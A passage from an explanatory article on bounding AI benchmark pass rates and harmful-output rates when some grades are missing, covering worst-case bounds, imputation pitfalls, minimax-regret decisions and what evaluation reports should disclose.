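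The model breaks the limit only if at least 11 of the 40 ungraded answers (27.5%) are harmful. That is more than 50 times the rate among the graded answers, which is about 0.5%. But a judge may fail to grade an answer precisely because the answer is dangerous, so unless the developer knows why the verdicts were unreadable, it would be unwise to dismiss this possibility without reading any of the 40 answers.

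Worst-case bounds are hardest to use for rare outcomes because the upper bound is the observed rate plus the share of grades that are missing. A developer can show that a rate is no higher than a limit only if the missing share is no larger than the gap between the observed rate and the limit, and that gap can't be larger than the limit. If 10 of 2,000 answers are known to be harmful and the limit is 1%, at most 10 grades can be missing. If none are known to be harmful and the limit is 0.1%, at most two can be missing. By comparison, if a model passes 60% of its graded answers, an evaluator could be missing a sixth of the grades, or 333 out of 2,000, and still show that the model passes at least half the tasks.

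A judge doesn't become more reliable because the harm it is looking for is rare. Running more prompts doesn't narrow the bounds either, and it can add to the grading people have to do. With 20,000 prompts and the same rates, there would be 100 harmful answers and 400 ungraded ones. The bounds would still be 0.5% and 2.5%, but people would have to find 300 harmless answers among the ungraded ones, instead of 30, to prove that the model meets the limit.

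### Which of two models is better

Suppose we compare model A, from the 1,000-task example, with model B, which has a grade for every task and a pass rate of 0.62. A's underlying capability is between 0.51 and 0.66, so either model could be better. A is better if more than 110 of its 150 ungraded answers (73%) would have passed. Of its graded answers, 60% passed.

If we assume that ungraded answers would pass no more often than graded ones, A's upper bound is 0.60 and we can conclude that B is better. If we assume only that the pass rates of graded and ungraded answers are within 0.2 of each other, we can't conclude this, because A could reach 0.63. For delivered performance, B is better whatever the missing grades are, because A's refusals count as failures and its upper bound is 0.56.

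Now suppose that the other model also has missing grades. Model C passes 600 of the 1,000 tasks, fails 300 and has no grade for 100, so its capability is between 0.60 and 0.70. A's capability minus C's is lowest when A is at its lower bound and C at its upper bound, and highest in the opposite case:

0.51 − 0.70 = −0.19

0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06

The range is 0.25 wide, the sum of the two missing shares. It includes zero, as it always does when the two models' intervals overlap.

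Having both models attempt the same tasks doesn't narrow these bounds on its own, though it usually reduces sampling error. If a task has no grade for either model, A might have passed it and C failed, or the reverse.

Shared tasks allow a useful extra assumption. Suppose 90 of the missing grades are on the same tasks for both models, as can happen when a judge refuses certain prompts whatever the answer. If we assume both models would have passed the same number of these 90 tasks, those tasks cancel out of the difference. That leaves 60 missing grades for A and 10 for C, so the difference is between −0.10 and −0.03 and C is better. Even if the assumption is not exactly right, C is still better as long as A would have passed fewer than 30 more of the 90 tasks than C. The missing grades would not cancel if they were all on different tasks.

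Sometimes a task cancels out of the comparison between two models without an assumption about pass rates. If both models gave the same final answer and only the verdicts are missing, a proper grader would have to give both the same grade.

An evaluator could instead compare A and C only on the 840 tasks with grades for both. That gives a single number for the difference, but only on those 840 tasks, not on all 1,000.

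### The precision of imputed figures

Imputing missing grades avoids a wide interval and gives a score with a small standard error. Banks and colleagues show how misleading this can be, using 2018/19 data from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing on the bank and building society savings of 4,422 households whose financial respondent was aged 50 to 74.

Of these households, 3,827 (86%) gave an exact amount. Interviewers asked the other 595 whether their savings were more or less than a few given figures, which put each household in a range. For 362 of them, the only upper limit was the assumed maximum of £300,000. Banks and colleagues compared the sharp bounds on the Gini coefficient with the results of common ways of handling the inexact answers.

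| Treatment of the 595 households | Gini coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.762 | 0.007 |
| Use the midpoint of each range | 0.734 | 0.006 |
| Use the mean of the exact answers in the range | 0.736 | 0.008 |
| Copy a randomly chosen exact answer in the range, and average ten such imputations | 0.757 | 0.007 |
| Allow any value in the range | 0.714 to 0.792 | |

The imputed estimates run from 0.734 to 0.757, a spread of a little under a third of the width of the identified set. The three methods give similar estimates partly because they all fill the ranges with typical values, so their agreement doesn't show that the missing amounts matter little. None of them allows for the possibility that people who won't state their savings tend to be near the top of their range, and we can't tell from the survey whether they are.

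The standard errors can even fall when the bounds widen. Banks and colleagues also studied a broader measure that included National Savings products and tax-free cash accounts. Fewer households gave exact answers to all the questions, and the width of the sharp bounds rose from 0.077 to 0.081. Yet the standard error fell for every imputation method. Anyone judging by standard errors alone would think the broader measure was more precise.

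The gap is larger when more data are missing. *Inference with Imputed Data* (Manski 2022) looks at American family poverty rates from a survey in which about 40% of families had missing income data. The Census Bureau fills in the missing data by copying answers from similar people.

| Year | Families with missing data | Poverty rate with imputation | Bounds without assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
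| 2001 | 43.6% | 14.6% | 11.0% to 31.5% |
| 2011 | 38.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% to 33.9% |

The imputed figures show poverty rising by three percentage points, but the bounds overlap so much that it could have fallen by more than 17 points. Poverty probably didn't fall that far, but the survey answers alone don't show that it rose.

The standard error of a benchmark score also leaves out the uncertainty from missing grades. In the 1,000-task example, dropping the 150 ungraded tasks gives a pass rate of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.017. Even with no sampling error, the underlying capability rate could be as much as 0.09 lower or 0.06 higher.

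### The dispute over width

Worst-case bounds have never been popular with applied researchers. Kline and Santos call them "overly conservative" for most applied problems, because they allow for patterns of missing data that most researchers would find implausible. Critics think it is misleading to treat 0.51 and 0.66 as seriously as 0.60. They also think a reader who sees the whole interval may wrongly conclude that the evaluation provided very little information.

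Manski's reply rests on his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Narrower bounds take stronger assumptions. If the data and the well-supported assumptions leave a wide interval, he thinks researchers should accept that they can't draw the conclusion they wanted. He argues that they often choose strong assumptions because the scientific community rewards striking findings and the public wants simple answers. A developer reporting on its own model has a similar incentive. Manski also sees wide bounds as a starting point for people who disagree about why data are missing, since they can all accept the bounds.

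An interval doesn't imply that every value in it is equally likely, and Banks and colleagues say so explicitly about theirs. Kline and Santos keep worst-case bounds as one end of a range of assumptions. The disagreement is mostly about what to do when the worst-case bounds are uninformative.

One could assign probabilities to the reasons why grades might be missing, but Dominitz and Manski, in their paper on artificial superintelligence, object that there is usually no credible basis for choosing those probabilities. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, however, Dominitz and Manski (2026) repeat an earlier warning that ignoring credible information is a form of nihilism, because it makes bad options look defensible. They admit that this advice is too loose to apply, since nobody has a good definition of "credible".

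The evidence from AI evaluations doesn't consistently favour either side. On GPQA, Fable 5 would apparently have answered at least 87% of its refused questions correctly, so the upper bound that critics consider implausible was close to the truth, but so was the score from dropping the refusals. The critics' case is weaker for rare harms, where a fairly extreme value could be true if the judge fails on dangerous answers.

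### Acting on a wide interval

A decision maker may have to choose between models before anyone can narrow the bounds. If one model's lower bound is above the other's upper bound, the choice is easy. Otherwise, the decision maker can use the minimax regret rule. An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result available, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

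Suppose a research group will receive versions of models A and B without safeguards, so it cares about their underlying capability. A's capability is between 0.51 and 0.66, and B's is 0.62. If the group chooses A, it could lose up to 0.62 − 0.51 = 0.11 compared with choosing B. If it chooses B, it could lose up to 0.66 − 0.62 = 0.04. B is therefore the minimax-regret choice.

In general, if the bounds are *L*ᴬ and *U*ᴬ for A and *L*ᴮ and *U*ᴮ for B, and neither model is certain to be better, the rule selects A when

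*U*ᴮ − *L*ᴬ < *U*ᴬ − *L*ᴮ

Rearranging this shows that the rule selects the model whose bounds have the higher midpoint. For pass rates, that is the same as counting every missing grade as half a pass. The midpoint is a reasonable basis for this choice, but not necessarily a good estimate of either model's capability.

A more cautious rule, maximin, selects the model with the higher lower bound. It would also select B over A, but the two rules can disagree. If the choice were between A and a model with bounds of 0.55 and 0.58, maximin would reject A because A's lower bound is only 0.51. Minimax regret would choose A, because the most the group could lose is 0.07 with A and 0.11 with the other model.

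The group could also split its tasks between A and B. Manski shows that the share minimax regret gives to B is

(*U*ᴮ − *L*ᴬ) / [(*U*ᴮ − *L*ᴬ) + (*U*ᴬ − *L*ᴮ)]

which is 0.11/0.15, or 73%. The group would then lose at most 0.029 on average per task, compared with 0.04 if it used only B. Splitting guarantees that some tasks go to the worse model, but it limits how bad the mistake can be.

The advice to split depends on how one measures regret and on sampling error. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) finds that the best rule for minimising average squared regret always splits, however narrow the identified set. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021) describes a rule for ordinary regret that splits when the identified set is wide compared with the sampling error in its endpoints. It also notes that more than one rule can achieve minimax regret.

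Minimax regret depends on the ends of the interval, so the complaint about implausible extremes applies to it too. In the earlier example, the model's harmful-output rate is between 0.5% and 2.5%. Suppose the harm from releasing it equals the benefit at a rate of 1%, and losses grow in proportion to the distance from that rate. The regret from releasing the model could then be as high as 1.5 points, and the regret from withholding it as high as 0.5. The minimax-regret choice is to withhold it, but only because many of the 40 ungraded answers might be harmful.

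Dominitz and Manski's 2026 paper shows how to give such possibilities less influence without ruling them out. Each possible state of the world gets a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1, and the decision maker multiplies the regret in that state by this degree before finding the maximum. The degrees aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to 1. This avoids a sharp cutoff, such as assuming that two pass rates differ by at most 0.2, under which a difference of 0.20 counts fully and one of 0.21 doesn't count at all.

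Suppose the developer gives full membership to rates of up to 1% and a membership of 0.2 to anything higher. The largest weighted regret from releasing the model is then 1.5 × 0.2, or 0.3 points, while withholding it still has a regret of 0.5. The rule therefore favours release, as it would for any membership below one third, and the log can't show whether 0.2 is more reasonable than 0.5. The method makes the judgement about plausibility explicit, but a developer who wants to release a model could still choose a membership low enough to justify it.

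The same weighting can fail badly with maximin. If all results are positive, multiplying one by a membership close to zero makes it look like the worst result, so the least plausible states have the most influence. Dominitz and Manski therefore recommend the weighting for minimax regret and for sums of results across states, but not for maximin.

### What to put in the report

Readers can make their own decisions only if the evaluator publishes enough to reconstruct the bounds. For underlying capability in the 1,000-task example, a report could contain the following:

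| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of tasks the model would pass if it attempted all of them and every answer had a correct grade |
| Graded answers | 510 passes and 340 failures |
| Missing grades, by reason | 100 refusals and 50 unreadable verdicts |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Bounds if ungraded answers pass no more often than graded ones | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Bounds if the two pass rates are within 0.2 of each other | 0.57 to 0.63 |
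| Worst-case bounds if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are only known to be at least 0.9 | 0.472 to 0.717 |
| Sampling error | 95% interval for capability of 0.484 to 0.685, using the worst-case bounds and treating the tasks as an independent random sample |

The counts should separate refusals from unreadable verdicts, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do for their judges, because a reader interested in delivered performance will count only the refusals as failures.

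The report should give separate bounds for each added assumption, with a reason to believe that assumption, so that readers who reject one can still use the bounds for the others. For each claim, it should also give the number of missing grades that would have to count against the claim to overturn it. Overturning the claim that A is worse than B would require 111 of the 150 missing grades to be passes.

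Publishing the result for each task is better still. A reader with only the totals for A and C can't tell that 90 of the missing grades are on the same tasks, so they can't use the assumption that showed C was better.
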